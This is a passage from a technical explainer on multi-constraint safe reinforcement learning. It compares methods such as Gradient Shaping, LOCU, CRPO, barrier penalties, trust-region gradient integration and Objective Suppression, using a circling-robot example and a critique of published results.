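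$$\mathrm{sim}(\text{speeding}, \text{boundary}) = \frac{5 \times 4 + 0 \times 3}{5 \times 5} = 0.8, \qquad \mathrm{sim}(\text{speeding}, \text{low speed}) = \frac{5 \times (-4) + 0 \times 3}{5 \times 5} = -0.8.$$

With the thresholds $\kappa$ and $\sigma$ both set to 0.7, speeding and the boundary are gradient-redundant, while speeding and low speed are gradient-conflicting. The boundary and low speed have a cosine of −0.28, so they are neither redundant nor conflicting by these thresholds.

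The angle matters because ordinary Lagrangian training adds the gradients together. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, a newer method for several constraints, show the effect by expanding the squared length of the sum. For two constraints it is

$$\lVert \lambda_1 g_1 + \lambda_2 g_2 \rVert^2 = \lambda_1^2 \lVert g_1 \rVert^2 + \lambda_2^2 \lVert g_2 \rVert^2 + 2\lambda_1\lambda_2\, g_1 \cdot g_2.$$

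With multipliers of 1, speeding and the boundary add up to $(9, 3)$, which has length 9.5. Speeding and low speed add up to $(1, 3)$, with length 3.2. Two gradients of length 5 at right angles would give 7.1. (Lim and Yoo use a different measure of length, but the pattern is the same.)

### Conflict is not infeasibility

These labels describe one policy at one moment. They are easy to confuse with facts about the rules themselves.

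A robot that exceeds 2 m/s on at most 20 steps also meets a limit of 20 steps above 3 m/s, because every step above 3 m/s is also above 2 m/s. This holds for every policy, regardless of the two costs' gradients. If a robot drives at a steady 2.5 m/s, a small change to its speed leaves the 3 m/s cost at zero. The gradient of that cost is therefore zero, so the cosine between the two gradients is undefined.

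When slowing down would prevent both speeding and boundary crossings, the gradients of the two costs may nearly coincide. Meeting one limit still doesn't guarantee meeting the other, because the robot could cross the boundary slowly or speed while staying inside it.

A robot driving at a steady 1.5 m/s obeys both a minimum speed of 1 m/s and a maximum of 2 m/s. Suppose instead that its speed varies from step to step, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, and that training can change only the average. Raising the average makes the robot too slow less often and too fast more often, so the gradients of the two costs have a cosine of −1 at every policy. At an average of 1.5 m/s, the robot is too slow on 4.8% of steps and too fast on another 4.8%, which meets limits of 5% each. No average meets limits of 4% each, so those constraints are infeasible unless the robot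 can also learn to drive more steadily. The cosine is the same under either set of limits because it doesn't depend on them.

Constraints that cannot all be satisfied together can also look redundant. Suppose a robot must park within 1 metre of each of two chargers that stand 10 metres apart. The costs are the distances to each charger, and the policy's parameters are the parking spot's coordinates. No spot satisfies both limits. But at a spot 100 metres from each charger, the cost gradients have a cosine of 0.995, because moving closer to one charger also means moving closer to the other. At the midpoint between the chargers, the cosine is −1.

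Other papers use "gradient conflict" to mean a conflict between reward and cost. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it means that, near an active constraint, a step that raises the reward also raises the cost. Almost any useful limit produces this conflict, even when it is the only limit. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes Gradient Shaping, which concerns several safety constraints, from another method that deals with conflict among objectives.

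### Four ways to combine the gradients

Yao and colleagues describe several training methods with one formula. The policy moves in the direction

$$\nabla J_r - \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \lambda_i \nabla J_i,$$

and the methods differ only in the weights $w_i$:

| Rule | Weights |
|---|---|
| Add all | 1 for every constraint |
| Random choice | 1 for one constraint drawn at random, 0 for the rest |
| Worst violation | 1 for the constraint with the largest $J_i - d_i$, 0 for the rest |
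| Gradient Shaping | $m/k$ for one constraint drawn from the $m$ that pass a filter, 0 for the rest |

The random rule adapts the CRPO algorithm by adding multipliers. The worst-violation rule compares the amounts by which costs exceed their limits without converting them to a common scale, so a constraint measured in large numbers tends to outrank the rest.

Gradient Shaping repeats the following steps at every policy update:

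1. Put the constraints in random order and compute the cosine for each pair.
2. Place the first constraint in a candidate set.
3. Take the remaining constraints in turn. Add a constraint if its cosine with every current candidate lies strictly between $-\sigma$ and $\kappa$, and otherwise skip it for this update.
4. Draw one of the $m$ candidates at random.
5. Multiply its weighted gradient $\lambda_i \nabla J_i$ by $m/k$ and use the result as the whole safety penalty.

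For the circling robot, if the speeding constraint comes first in the random order, the filter drops the other two and speeding gets a weight of 1/3. If the boundary or low-speed constraint comes first, the filter drops only speeding, and one of the remaining two, drawn at random, gets a weight of 2/3. Averaged over the random orders and draws, the weights are 1/9 for speeding and 2/9 for each of the others. Random choice would give each constraint an average weight of 1/3, and adding all three would give each a weight of 1.

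At equal multipliers, the filter applies a much weaker safety penalty than adding all the gradients does, with a total weight of 5/9 instead of 3. The multipliers can grow to make up the difference, but this takes time. None of the four rules divides the full sum by $k$, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of choosing among gradients from the benefit of a weaker penalty.

### A convergence bound that doesn't shrink to zero

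Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the size of the filtered cost gradient. If $G$ is the greatest length of any cost gradient, $L$ a bound on curvature, $\alpha$ the step size and $T$ the number of updates, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \nabla J_{\text{filtered}} \rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{J_c(\theta_0) - J_c^*}{T\alpha} \;+\; G^2\big(\mathbb{E}[N_R] + \mathbb{E}[N_C]\big) \;+\; \frac{\alpha G^2 L}{2}.$$

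Here $J_c(\theta_0)$ is the cost at the start and $J_c^*$ is the lowest possible cost. $N_R$ and $N_C$ are the numbers of constraints that the filter removes in one update for redundancy and for conflict, respectively. Longer training shrinks the first term, and smaller steps shrink the last. The middle term remains as long as the filter keeps removing constraints.

This residual error is large. If the filter removes one constraint per update on average, the middle term is $G^2$. But leaving the multipliers aside, the squared length of the filtered gradient can't exceed $G^2$ anyway, because the filtered gradient is a single cost gradient times a weight of at most 1. When two constraints overlap or conflict throughout training, the filter removes exactly one at every update, so the theorem adds no information in the cases the method is meant for.

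Yao and colleagues regard the residual as an advantage because noise can carry an agent out of a poor local optimum. This may happen, but an upper bound on a gradient doesn't show that it does. A small cost gradient also doesn't mean that the policy is safe. With a binary speeding cost, the gradient is close to zero even when the robot drives far above the limit on every step.

### Results on the circle and goal tasks

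The evidence for Gradient Shaping is mainly experimental. Yao and colleagues tested it on tasks from two benchmarks. In the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, a simulated ball, car or drone earns reward for following a circle. In the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, a point robot or a car drives to goals. The easier version of each task had two binary costs that they expected to overlap, one for crossing a boundary or colliding and one for high speed. The harder version added a cost for low speed, which they expected to conflict with the one for high speed.

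The circle-task experiments combined each update rule with four base algorithms (PPO, TRPO, SAC and DDPG), all with adjustable multipliers. The goal-task experiments used only PPO. Each result is an average over five training runs and 20 test episodes. The safety score is the largest normalised cost, meaning the highest ratio of cost return to limit across the constraints. A score above 1 means the agent exceeded at least one limit.

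The table gives the mean reward, then the mean largest normalised cost. The circle rows average over the four base algorithms, and the goal rows average over the two robots.

| Task | Gradient Shaping | Add all | Random choice | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball circle, two costs | 250.1, 1.10 | 237.6, 1.03 | 279.5, 2.21 | 250.6, 1.16 |
| Car circle, two costs | 216.7, 1.11 | 141.8, 2.05 | 220.9, 1.76 | 156.8, 1.01 |
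| Drone circle, two costs | 367.4, 0.92 | 230.3, 0.84 | 425.4, 2.21 | 242.3, 0.84 |
| Ball circle, three costs | 293.1, 0.77 | 164.3, 1.68 | 696.3, 2.92 | 98.9, 1.81 |
| Car circle, three costs | 197.4, 0.72 | 22.3, 2.94 | 213.0, 1.46 | 4.7, 2.73 |
| Drone circle, three costs | 551.2, 1.01 | 311.8, 1.75 | 633.5, 3.06 | 314.3, 1.70 |
| Goal, two costs | 23.7, 0.98 | 0.9, 1.08 | 24.8, 1.39 | 4.7, 1.30 |
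| Goal, three costs | 10.2, 1.01 | 2.5, 1.07 | 14.4, 1.81 | 0.1, 1.41 |

These averages are calculated from the individual results, because eight of the averages printed in the paper don't match their rows. The largest error is in the ball task with three costs, where the printed average reward for random choice is 503.8 instead of 696.3. Some individual entries look doubtful too. For the car's goal task with three costs, the rewards are 2.22 ± 5.20 for Gradient Shaping and −2.22 ± 5.20 for adding all. These differ only in sign, which may be a copying error.

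Gradient Shaping did best with three costs. On the car's circle task, it earned nearly as much reward as random choice while staying within the limits on average. Adding all the gradients and penalising the worst violation each earned almost no reward, and both still ended with a cost nearly three times its limit. Gradient Shaping met every limit in eight of the twelve combinations of robot and algorithm on the three-cost circle tasks. Random choice and penalising the worst violation each did so in one, and adding all the gradients did so in none.

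The ranking was different on the two-cost circle tasks, where adding all the gradients met the limits in seven of the twelve combinations and Gradient Shaping met them in only five. Gradient Shaping usually earned more reward, but for the ball it exceeded a limit with all four algorithms. Over all 28 combinations, including the goal tasks, it exceeded a limit in 13, in most cases by 11% or less. The largest overruns were 40% for the car with SAC and 20% for the ball with TRPO, both with two costs.

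Averages over algorithms also hide large differences between them. On the car task with two costs, Adding all has a mean ratio of 2.05, but its ratio was 5.57 with SAC, with a standard deviation of 12.24, and averaged 0.88 with the other three algorithms. On the ball task with three costs, Gradient Shaping's low mean of 0.77 depends on a ratio of 0.14 with SAC. Its ratios with the other three were between 0.93 and 1.04.

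Random choice earned the most reward in every row, but its average also broke a limit in every row. It can still work, since random choice with DDPG earned a reward of 213.6 at a ratio of 0.88 on the car task with three costs.

Yao and colleagues also tested the rules with more constraints by adding ones with similar speed thresholds and boundary positions to the ball task. The adding-all and worst-violation rules struggled to learn safe policies, random choice learned a rewarding but unsafe one, and Gradient Shaping performed consistently. This test especially favours Gradient Shaping because the added constraints are near-copies, which it filters out. The result might not hold for ten distinct constraints.

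### Does overlap make an agent too cautious?

Yao and colleagues give two reasons why adding gradients leads to poor rewards. Redundant constraints make the agent overestimate the effort that safety requires, so it becomes too cautious. Conflicting constraints trap it in a local optimum close to where it started.

Overlapping constraints need not change the final policy, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that simply averaging the gradients should lead to the optimal one. Suppose the designer enters the speed limit twice by mistake. The two multipliers rise and fall together, so the total penalty on speeding changes twice as fast as it should, but at the optimum they add up to the value a single multiplier would have had. So duplicating a constraint is like doubling its multiplier's step size. The penalty may overshoot and the robot may drive too slowly for a while, but the designer could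 correct this by halving the step size.

The drone's results with two costs fit the explanation. Adding all gave a reward of 230 at a ratio of 0.84, so the agents left part of their limits unused, while Gradient Shaping gave a reward of 367 at a ratio of 0.92. On the goal tasks with two costs, though, adding all gave rewards of 1.54 with the point robot and 0.18 with the car, at ratios of 1.03 and 1.12. Gradient Shaping gave 16.74 and 30.57. Overcautious agents should stay well below their limits, but the agents trained by adding all slightly exceeded theirs and seem not to have learned the task at all.

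With three costs, ordinary caution can't explain the failures on the circle tasks, because agents trained by adding all the costs exceeded a limit every time. The ball trained with SAC earned a reward of 0.06 and finished at 3.57 times a limit, with little variation between runs. A ball that barely moves would be expected to produce this result, since it would break the minimum-speed rule on almost every step. The single ratio can't confirm this explanation because it doesn't show which limit the ball exceeded.

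### Can the filter neglect a rule?

An obvious worry about dropping gradients is that the agent stops paying attention to one of the rules. For overlapping constraints, the loss is limited. To a first approximation, a small step of length $s$ against $g_i$ changes cost $j$ by

$$\Delta J_j \approx -s\,\lVert g_j \rVert\, \mathrm{sim}(i,j).$$

With a cosine of 0.8, a step that targets speeding lowers the boundary cost 80% as much as a step of the same length aimed at the boundary. When constraints conflict, the cosine is negative. At −0.8, a step that targets low speed raises the speeding cost 80% as much as a step of the same length aimed at speeding would lower it.

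Adding two conflicting gradients can work better than choosing one. For speeding and low speed, the sum is $(1, 3)$, and a small step against it lowers both costs, mainly by making the robot weave less. Adding the gradients cancels only the part where they conflict. Choosing between them at random gives the same direction on average over many updates, but the robot alternates between going too fast and too slow along the way. If the gradients are exactly opposite and equally long, the sum is zero and only the reward moves the policy. In that case, choosing at random can help the policy get unstuck.

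The random order ensures that no constraint is ignored permanently. Each constraint comes first in one update out of $k$ on average, and the first constraint always passes the filter. A skipped constraint that exceeds its limit also gets a larger multiplier, so its gradient has more weight when it next passes the filter. But in the robot example, the speeding constraint still gets half the average weight of the other two, only because it overlaps with one and conflicts with the other.

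The algorithm as printed also has a gap, because it compares gradients without checking whether either constraint's multiplier is zero. Suppose the robot is far below its speeding limit, so the multiplier on speeding is zero, but is over its boundary limit. When speeding comes first, the filter drops the boundary constraint and leaves only speeding, whose penalty is zero. The robot then trains on reward alone for that update, even though it is breaking the boundary limit. Removing constraints with a zero multiplier before the filter would fix this.

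### Later tests and alternatives

Lim and Yoo retested Gradient Shaping with its creators' code on the same circle tasks, with five training runs per method. The PPO agents did not reliably follow the circle with or without the filter, so Lim and Yoo left them out of the later experiments. In 2023, PPO with the filter had earned 271.6 on the two-cost ball task, at a ratio of 1.03.

Tuning may account for part of the difference. Lim and Yoo trained PPO with the filter on the three-cost ball task under 30 settings of the controller that adjusts the multipliers, and only a narrow range of them kept the boundary cost fairly stable. The filter changes how the constraint gradients combine, but the multipliers still need careful tuning. Lim and Yoo used the original code, but they were promoting a competing method, so this isn't a neutral retest.

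They object to the cosine itself because it depends on how the policy is parameterized. Suppose the designer measures the robot's weaving in units ten times as large. The policy and its behaviour stay the same, but the second number in every gradient becomes ten times as large. The boundary and low-speed gradients change from $(4, 3)$ and $(-4, 3)$ to $(4, 30)$ and $(-4, 30)$, and their cosine rises from −0.28 to 0.97. The cosine for speeding and the boundary, which were redundant at 0.8, falls to 0.13. This matters for neural networks because their parameters have no natural units.

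Lim and Yoo instead use

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{g_i^\top F^{-1} g_j}{\sqrt{g_i^\top F^{-1} g_i}\,\sqrt{g_j^\top F^{-1} g_j}},$$

where the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities of the robot's actions. Changing a parameter's units changes $F$ in a way that cancels out of $\rho_{ij}$.

Their method, LOCU, groups constraints whose gradients are nearly parallel or nearly opposite, and uses one representative of each group to define the directions in which the policy may move. Unlike Gradient Shaping, it still enforces the limit of every constraint in the group that could matter for the update. A minimum-speed and a maximum-speed constraint can therefore share one direction, with each limiting how far the policy moves one way along it. Keeping all the limits is sensible because constraints with similar gradients can still respond differently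 to the same step. Lim and Yoo prove that for $\rho_{ij} = 0.95$, the difference can reach 32% of the largest response that a step of the permitted size could produce.

The overlap test used the three-cost ball task with up to three versions of each rule, nine constraints in all. The added speed rules were stricter than the originals, narrowing the permitted range from 60–100% of the base limit to 70–90%. This made some loss of reward unavoidable, regardless of the gradients. LOCU met every limit and lost about 21% of its return. The other methods lost between 13% and 32% and often exceeded limits.

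A second experiment isolates redundancy better. Lim and Yoo gave a simulated two-legged robot six constraints, then added two looser versions of each, such as tilt limits of 20° and 25° alongside the original 15°. Any policy that meets the original six limits also meets the looser ones. LOCU kept its reward and met all 18 limits. By the end of training, it enforced an average of about five constraints per update. The experiment compared LOCU only with itself, so it doesn't show how Gradient Shaping would have performed.

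Other recent methods keep conflicting gradients but alter them. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a variant of PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that opposes another. Standard PCGrad changes the speeding gradient from $(5, 0)$ to $(1.8, 2.4)$ and the low-speed gradient from $(-4, 3)$ to $(0, 3)$. Their sum is $(1.8, 5.4)$, which points the same way as the plain sum but is 1.8 times as long. The paper applies its variant to objectives without limits, and also tracks the fraction of gradient pairs that conflict throughout training. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) looks for a direction that improves both reward and cost, but compares their gradients with respect to the robot's action rather than the policy's parameters.

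A constraint can also stop applying for a reason unrelated to the other constraints. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disables a constraint only when the agent's sampled action would already move it away from a violation. For example, a robot near the boundary would ignore the boundary rule when it sampled an inward turn, but the rule would apply again as soon as it sampled an outward turn.

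## Other methods for meeting several constraints

Learned multipliers can make costs swing around their limits for much of training. Several other methods keep the costs separate but either drop the learned multipliers or calculate new multipliers at every update. They differ most in how they treat a policy that breaks several limits at once, as an untrained policy often does.

### One broken limit at a time

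CRPO, which Xu and colleagues published in 2021, acts on a cost only when its constraint fails. Before every update, it checks whether each cost return is within a tolerance $\eta$ of its limit. The update is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \begin{cases} \theta + \alpha\,\nabla J_r & \text{if } J_i \le d_i + \eta \text{ for every } i, \\ \theta - \alpha\,\nabla J_j & \text{otherwise, for one } j \text{ with } J_j > d_j + \eta. \end{cases}$$

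With a tolerance of 1, CRPO trains a circling robot for reward alone when the robot averages 20.5 steps of speeding and 4 steps out of bounds. If it averages 24 and 8, CRPO picks one of the two rules and reduces only that rule's cost. The random-choice rule in the Gradient Shaping experiments is a variant of this update. The tolerance stops small measurement errors from interrupting progress on the reward, but it also lets the final policy exceed a limit by up to 1 step. A designer who can't accept 21 steps of speeding can set the limit to 19.

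CRPO has no multipliers, but the mix of updates has the same effect. Suppose that, near a settled policy, $n_0$ updates raise the reward and $n_i$ updates reduce cost $i$. With small steps of equal size, the policy moves in the direction

$$n_0 \nabla J_r - \sum_i n_i \nabla J_i,$$

which is the Lagrangian direction with multipliers $n_i/n_0$. When speeding earns 1 point per step and leaving the boundary earns 3, the robot needs one speeding update and three boundary updates for every reward update. Only a fifth of its updates then raise the reward.

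CRPO assumes that the agent can measure each cost return well enough to tell which limits it breaks. Its main weakness appears when the agent breaks several limits at once. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, point out that an agent may be slow to reach the limits if each update considers only one. Suppose the robot is 4 steps over its speeding limit and 2 over its low-speed limit, with the same gradients as before, $(5, 0)$ and $(-4, 3)$. An update of length 1 against the speeding gradient lowers the speeding cost by 5 but raises the low-speed cost by 4. An update of the same length against the low-speed gradient lowers the low-speed cost by 5 but raises the speeding cost by 4. Each pair of updates therefore lowers each cost by only 1, and if the gradients stay the same, the robot needs eight updates to meet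 both limits.

### Barriers and exact penalties

Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO) discourages the agent from getting close to a limit in the first place. It adds the logarithm of each constraint's slack to the reward:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_i \log\big(d_i - J_i(\pi)\big).$$

The constant $t$ sets how sharp the barrier is. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe such penalties as tiny inside the feasible region and rising towards infinity at its edge. The gradient is

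$$\nabla J_r - \sum_i \frac{1}{t\,(d_i - J_i)}\,\nabla J_i,$$

so each cost has a weight of $1/(t \times \text{slack})$. With $t = 1$, the weight is 0.1 at a slack of 10 and 2 at a slack of 0.5, which is 20 times as strong. An ordinary multiplier would be falling in both cases, because the policy is within its limit.

The barrier is also insensitive to units. Counting each step of speeding as 10 instead of 1, with a limit of 200 instead of 20, multiplies both the slack and the gradient by 10, so their ratio stays the same. With learned multipliers, the same change made the penalty grow 100 times as fast.

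But training has to start from a policy that meets every limit, because the barrier is infinite at zero slack and the logarithm is undefined beyond the limit. If a program applied the gradient formula anyway to a robot half a step over its limit, the weight would be −2, and the update would increase the cost. With only speeding and boundary limits, training can start from a robot that stands still. Adding a minimum-speed rule makes standing still a violation, so the designer has to find another starting policy that meets all three limits.

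The barrier also keeps the robot away from limits that it could safely reach. At the best policy, each cost's weight equals the reward that one more step of violation would earn, which is 1 for speeding and 3 for the boundary. With $t = 1$, the robot therefore leaves a slack of 1 step on speeding and 1/3 of a step on the boundary, and earns 33 extra points instead of 35. Setting $t = 20$ reduces the shortfall to 0.1 points but leaves a slack of only 0.05 steps on speeding. A cost estimate averaged over 20 episodes can easily be wrong by more than that, and the barrier is undefined if the estimate exceeds the limit.

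Sun and colleagues replace the barrier with an exact penalty, which is finite for every policy:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - \sigma \sum_i \max\big(0,\; J_i(\pi) - d_i\big).$$

Training can then start from any policy. They prove that this problem has the same best policy as the constrained one if $\sigma$ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. For the robot, $\sigma$ must be at least 3. If it were 2, each extra step out of bounds would still gain the robot a point. Nobody knows the largest multiplier in advance, and the same $\sigma$ must work for every constraint, even when one cost is measured in megawatts and another in steps.

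Sun and colleagues also prove that, from any starting policy, the total excess over all limits never increases from one update to the next. A robot that goes from exceeding its speeding limit by 4 steps to exceeding its boundary limit by 3.5 steps satisfies this guarantee, though its designer may think it has got worse. The proof covers an idealised algorithm. The practical version uses a trust region instead, because the idealised algorithm can take very small steps.

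### Trust regions with several limits

A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the current one for its estimates to remain reliable. Constrained Policy Optimization, which Ray and colleagues tested in Safety Gym, looks for the best update inside that region. If $g_i$ is the gradient of cost $i$ and $\Delta$ is the change in the policy's parameters, the problem with several constraints is

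$$\max_\Delta \; \nabla J_r \cdot \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i + g_i \cdot \Delta \le d_i \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \epsilon.$$

The matrix $H$ measures how much a change in the parameters alters the robot's choice of actions, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the region. Solving the problem gives new multipliers at every update, so they can't lag behind the policy. The method assumes that each cost changes linearly over the step, so a cost that curves can exceed its limit even when the linear estimate stays within it.

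With several constraints, a starting policy can be infeasible, meaning that no permitted update meets all the limits, even when each limit could be met on its own. Suppose the trust region is a circle of radius 1 and the robot is again 4 steps over on speeding and 2 over on low speed. It could meet the speeding limit with a step of length 0.8, or the low-speed limit with a step of length 0.4. But the shortest step that meets both is $(-0.8, -1.73)$, which has length 1.9 and falls outside the trust region.

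Kim and colleagues handle this case with gradient integration, which finds the smallest step that would reduce every broken cost by a target amount:

$$\min_\Delta \; \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i \cdot \Delta + c_i \le 0 \;\text{ for every } i,$$

$$c_i = \min\Big(\sqrt{2\epsilon\, g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i},\;\; J_i - d_i + \zeta\Big).$$

The method then shortens the step to fit the trust region. The first term in $c_i$ is the largest reduction in cost $i$ that one permitted step could achieve, so a cost with large units can't dominate the update. The second term is the excess plus a small margin $\zeta$. If a constraint has slack beyond the margin, $c_i$ is negative, and the update may use up that slack.

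With the margin set to zero, the shortened step cuts both of the robot's excesses by 52%, from 4 to 1.9 steps and from 2 to 0.95. A second update meets both limits, while CRPO takes eight updates.

Kim and colleagues prove that gradient integration meets all the limits in a finite number of updates if the trust region is small enough. They assume that the constraints are smooth and convex functions of the parameters, that the eigenvalues of $H$ stay above some positive number, and that some policy meets every limit by more than $\zeta$. They defend these assumptions as common in related work, but the cost returns of a neural network policy are generally not convex in its parameters. If two broken constraints had exactly opposite gradients, no step could reduce both costs, and the problem would have no solution.

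One method limits the expected cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The designer chooses how cautious to be, which sets the multiple. At one middle setting, the multiple is 0.8, so a robot that averages 4 steps out of bounds with a standard deviation of 3 scores 6.4 and fails its limit of 5. The method requires critics that predict the whole distribution of each cost.

In simulated walking tasks with several constraints, the full method took about half as many steps to satisfy them all as the next-best method. The full method uses both the new critics and gradient integration, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Kim and colleagues report that gradient integration brought policies back within their limits more stably than reducing one cost at a time.

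### Projection onto each limit in turn

Projection methods first update the policy to increase reward, ignoring the constraints, then move to the nearest policy that meets them. Sun and colleagues warn that the resulting policies are often too conservative to be useful.

When there are several constraints, finding the nearest policy that meets them all is itself a constrained problem. Han, Zhang and colleagues at Beijing Jiaotong University published a method for this, First-Order Projection-based Multi-Constraint Optimization (FPMCO), in *Frontiers of Computer Science* in August 2025. According to a press notice, Frontiers Journals' *Multi-Constraint Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Environments* (2026), FPMCO splits the task into sub-problems and uses a projection to enforce each set of constraints. It measures the distance between policies by KL divergence and uses only gradients,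 so it needs less computation than methods that also use second derivatives.

The simplest version of the idea projects onto one constraint, then the next, and repeats. With ordinary straight-line distance, the robot that is 4 steps over on speeding and 2 over on low speed first moves just far enough to meet the speeding limit. This raises its low-speed excess to 5.2. Projecting onto the low-speed limit then puts it 4.16 steps over on speeding, slightly worse than at the start. Each projection after the first leaves an excess 0.8 times as large as the one before, so it takes about 18 more to bring the excess below 0.1. When constraints overlap, as speeding and the boundary do, projecting onto one limit also helps with the other, and the process is much faster.

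Projecting onto each limit in turn assumes that some policy meets all the limits. In the earlier example of a robot whose speed varies, no average speed kept both the slow steps and the fast steps below 4%. Projection would switch that robot's average speed back and forth between 1.525 and 1.475 m/s forever.

Frontiers Journals claims in a notice that FPMCO achieved higher rewards than other algorithms while satisfying several constraints. This is weak evidence, because the tests used a benchmark that Han and colleagues built themselves and the text of the notice includes no numbers.

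### Weakening the reward near danger

In *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024) object that a limit on average cost permits dangerous behaviour in rare situations. They aim to keep each predicted cost low in every state the agent can reach. Their method, Objective Suppression, reduces the weight on the reward wherever a violation looks likely.

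A separate safety critic for each rule estimates $Q_i(s,a)$, the discounted number of future steps on which the agent will break rule $i$. The policy gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(e^{-\kappa \sum_i Q_i}\, Q_r - \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^2\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\Big],$$

where $Q_r$ is the expected reward and $\kappa$ and $w_i$ are constants. With one rule and both constants at 1, a predicted cost of 0.1 leaves the reward at 90% of its full weight. A predicted cost of 2 leaves 14%. Dividing the weight on the cost by the weight on the reward gives the equivalent of a multiplier for each state, and it rises from 0.11 to 14.8 between these two cases.

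The formula contains no cost limits. Zhou and colleagues connect it to a constrained problem by assuming that the permitted cost is close to zero, so the circling robot's designer couldn't enter her limits of 20 and 5. She would have to find suitable values of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $\kappa$ by trial and error, much as she would with fixed penalties.

In the experiments, Zhou and colleagues added Objective Suppression to Recovery RL, a method in which a second policy takes over when the first is about to do something unsafe. They tested it on a simulated driving benchmark, with three training runs per method:

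| Method | Reward | Collisions | Out-of-lane cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalties | 159.42 ± 15.96 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 63.03 ± 3.93 |
| Recovery RL | 124.80 ± 50.19 | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 33.35 ± 19.76 |
| With Objective Suppression | 83.17 ± 23.12 | 0.078 ± 0.008 | 13.04 ± 8.82 |

Collisions were about two thirds lower than with Recovery RL, and the out-of-lane cost was 61% lower. The reward was also a third lower, which Zhou and colleagues call a small decrease. The reward measures progress along the route, and a car that makes less progress has fewer chances to crash. Per unit of reward, collisions still fell by about half and the out-of-lane cost by 41%, so reduced progress explains only part of the improvement. These figures are rough because they come from three runs whose results varied widely.

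The second test used a four-legged simulated robot that had to avoid moving obstacles without collapsing. Collisions fell from 6.47 with Recovery RL to 4.36 at $\kappa = 3$ and 2.93 at $\kappa = 1$, while collapses rose from 0.42 to 0.43 and 0.54, respectively. It is surprising that there were more collisions at $\kappa = 3$ than at $\kappa = 1$, because a larger $\kappa$ suppresses the reward more. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that $\kappa$ still needs tuning. Recovery RL was no easier to tune. The robot ignored obstacles when the weight on collapsing was high and tended to collapse in front of them when it was low.

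A variant tested on proprietary data from thousands of miles of real driving reduced the collision rate by 2% and harsh braking by 38% compared with Recovery RL alone. The reduction in collisions was far smaller than in the simulated benchmark.

### Ranking objectives instead of limiting them

A designer may know that one rule matters more than another but be unable to set a limit for either. The designer can then use a lexicographic ordering, in which the agent optimises the most important objective first and uses the next one only to choose among the policies that do best on the first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics as an example.

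Their simpler algorithm learns a separate value for each objective and filters the available actions. It keeps the actions within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best on the first objective, then those within $\tau$ of the best remaining action on the second, and so on. Suppose the robot ranks the boundary first, speeding second and reward third, with $\tau = 0.1$:

| Action | Expected boundary cost | Expected speeding cost | Expected reward |
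|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Turn sharply at full speed | 0.05 | 1 | 5 |
| Turn wide at full speed | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |

The boundary filter removes the wide turn and the speeding filter removes the sharp one, so the robot brakes. The designer's original limits allow 20 steps of speeding, so under them the robot could have taken the sharp turn on many laps. A strict ranking instead minimizes speeding before it maximizes the reward.

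A problem with ranked objectives, however, always has a solution. If the robot must spend at least 7 steps out of bounds, a limit of 5 is infeasible, but the robot can still minimise the boundary cost and then go on to the next objective. In the formal definition, each objective except the last has a tolerance, which is how far its total return may fall short of the best achievable value. If both costs can reach zero, tolerances of 5 and 20 reproduce the designer's limits exactly. If the lowest possible boundary cost is 7, a tolerance of 5 permits a cost of up to 12.

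The tolerance $\tau$ in the algorithm applies to single actions, and small losses accumulate. Skalse and colleagues bound the loss on the top objective by $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ in the long run. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.1$, this bound is 10, twice the designer's boundary limit. To guarantee the correct ranking, $\tau$ must be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions, which nobody can generally know in advance. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the unsafe ones. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms don't guarantee safety during learning.

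A second algorithm uses policy gradients. It improves the top objective, records the level it reaches, and then improves the next one while keeping the first within a tolerance of that level. It enforces this limit with multipliers, so it isn't a complete alternative to them. Because the agent has already reached each level, the tolerance leaves room for a policy that satisfies every constraint strictly, as Slater's condition requires. All the objectives train at the same time, with slower learning rates for the less important ones, so with a long ranking the agent learns the last objective, usually the task itself, very slowly.

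### Eleven constraints with one critic

In *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to work in lunar gravity under eleven constraints. They didn't want eleven cost critics. They argue that each cost needs its own critic, which requires specialised code and rules out standard reinforcement learning software. A mixed critic could also have enforced separate limits, though its targets would have drifted.

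They instead used Constraints as Terminations, a scheme from 2024 in which a violation takes away part of the robot's future reward. At each step, the fraction lost is

$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i \times \min\Big(1,\; \frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}}\Big).$$

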